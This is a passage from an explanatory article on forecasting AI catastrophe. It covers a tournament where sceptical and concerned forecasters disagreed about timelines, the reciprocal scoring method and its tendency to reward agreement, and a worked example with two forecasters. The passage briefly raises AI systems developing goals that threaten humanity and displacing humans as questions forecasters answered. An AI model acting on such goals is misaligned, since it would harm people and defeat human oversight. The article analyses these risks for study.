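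The two sides of the collaboration also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median probability they gave for AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen next, including how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

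The gap nearly closed when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as AI halving the human population or making most people's lives miserable. The median was then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. No question due by 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

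Both groups did find one kind of near-term evidence very informative: whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information.

### Scoring people against each other

If other people's views carry information, researchers can score forecasts against them before the outcome is known. In *reciprocal scoring*, each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and that group predicts the first group's median. The organisers can score everyone as soon as the answers are in, even on questions about 2100. The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other group to get close to the truth, because then the best way to predict that group's median is to work out the true answer as carefully as possible.

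In 2021 Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, on questions that did have answers. These forecasters were about as accurate as forecasters who were rewarded for predicting the outcomes. This shows that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an honest effort on ordinary questions. On those questions, careful forecasters can expect each other to find the same evidence and read it in much the same way, but people who forecast AI catastrophe can't expect that.

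The main objection is that the method can reward agreement instead of truth. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 0.1% but expects the other group's median to be 5%, because most of its members have read a well-known estimate of 5%. If the penalty is the squared gap between prediction and median, the forecaster expects a penalty of (0.05 − 0.001)² = 0.0024 for reporting 0.1% and no penalty for reporting 5%. The other group may be reasoning the same way, so both groups could report 5% and get perfect scores even if nobody in either group believed it.

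If a forecaster finds evidence that the others missed, it helps them estimate the risk but not predict the other group's median. Organisers could also ask for forecasters' own beliefs, but if they score only the predictions about others, forecasters lose the incentive to think hard about the question itself.

The 2022 tournament used a version of this method for its distant questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better at judging both people and risks, or their own views may have been close to the average, which would have made the average easier to guess. The institute is treating skill at predicting others' answers as a possible early sign of long-range accuracy, but it can't check that until more of the distant questions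 resolve.

Other shortcuts suggest the opposite. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had both done well in Alexander's yearly forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that community ties could explain it.

### What remains untestable

Imagine two forecasters, Dina and Erik, who both give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030.

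| | Dina | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction by 2100 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Risk if the sign appears | 15% | 0.15% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 2.5% | 0.025% |

Both sets of numbers are consistent, and in each, today's estimate is the right average of the later ones. Suppose Dina and Erik are also equally good at forecasting next year's AI benchmarks, and both correctly predict the median answer of a panel of experts.

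If the sign appears, Dina will change her estimate to 15% and Erik will change his to 0.15%, as they said they would. The sign doesn't favour either forecast, because both gave it a 20% chance. They disagree by a factor of 100 about how often such a sign is followed by extinction, and there are no cases to count.
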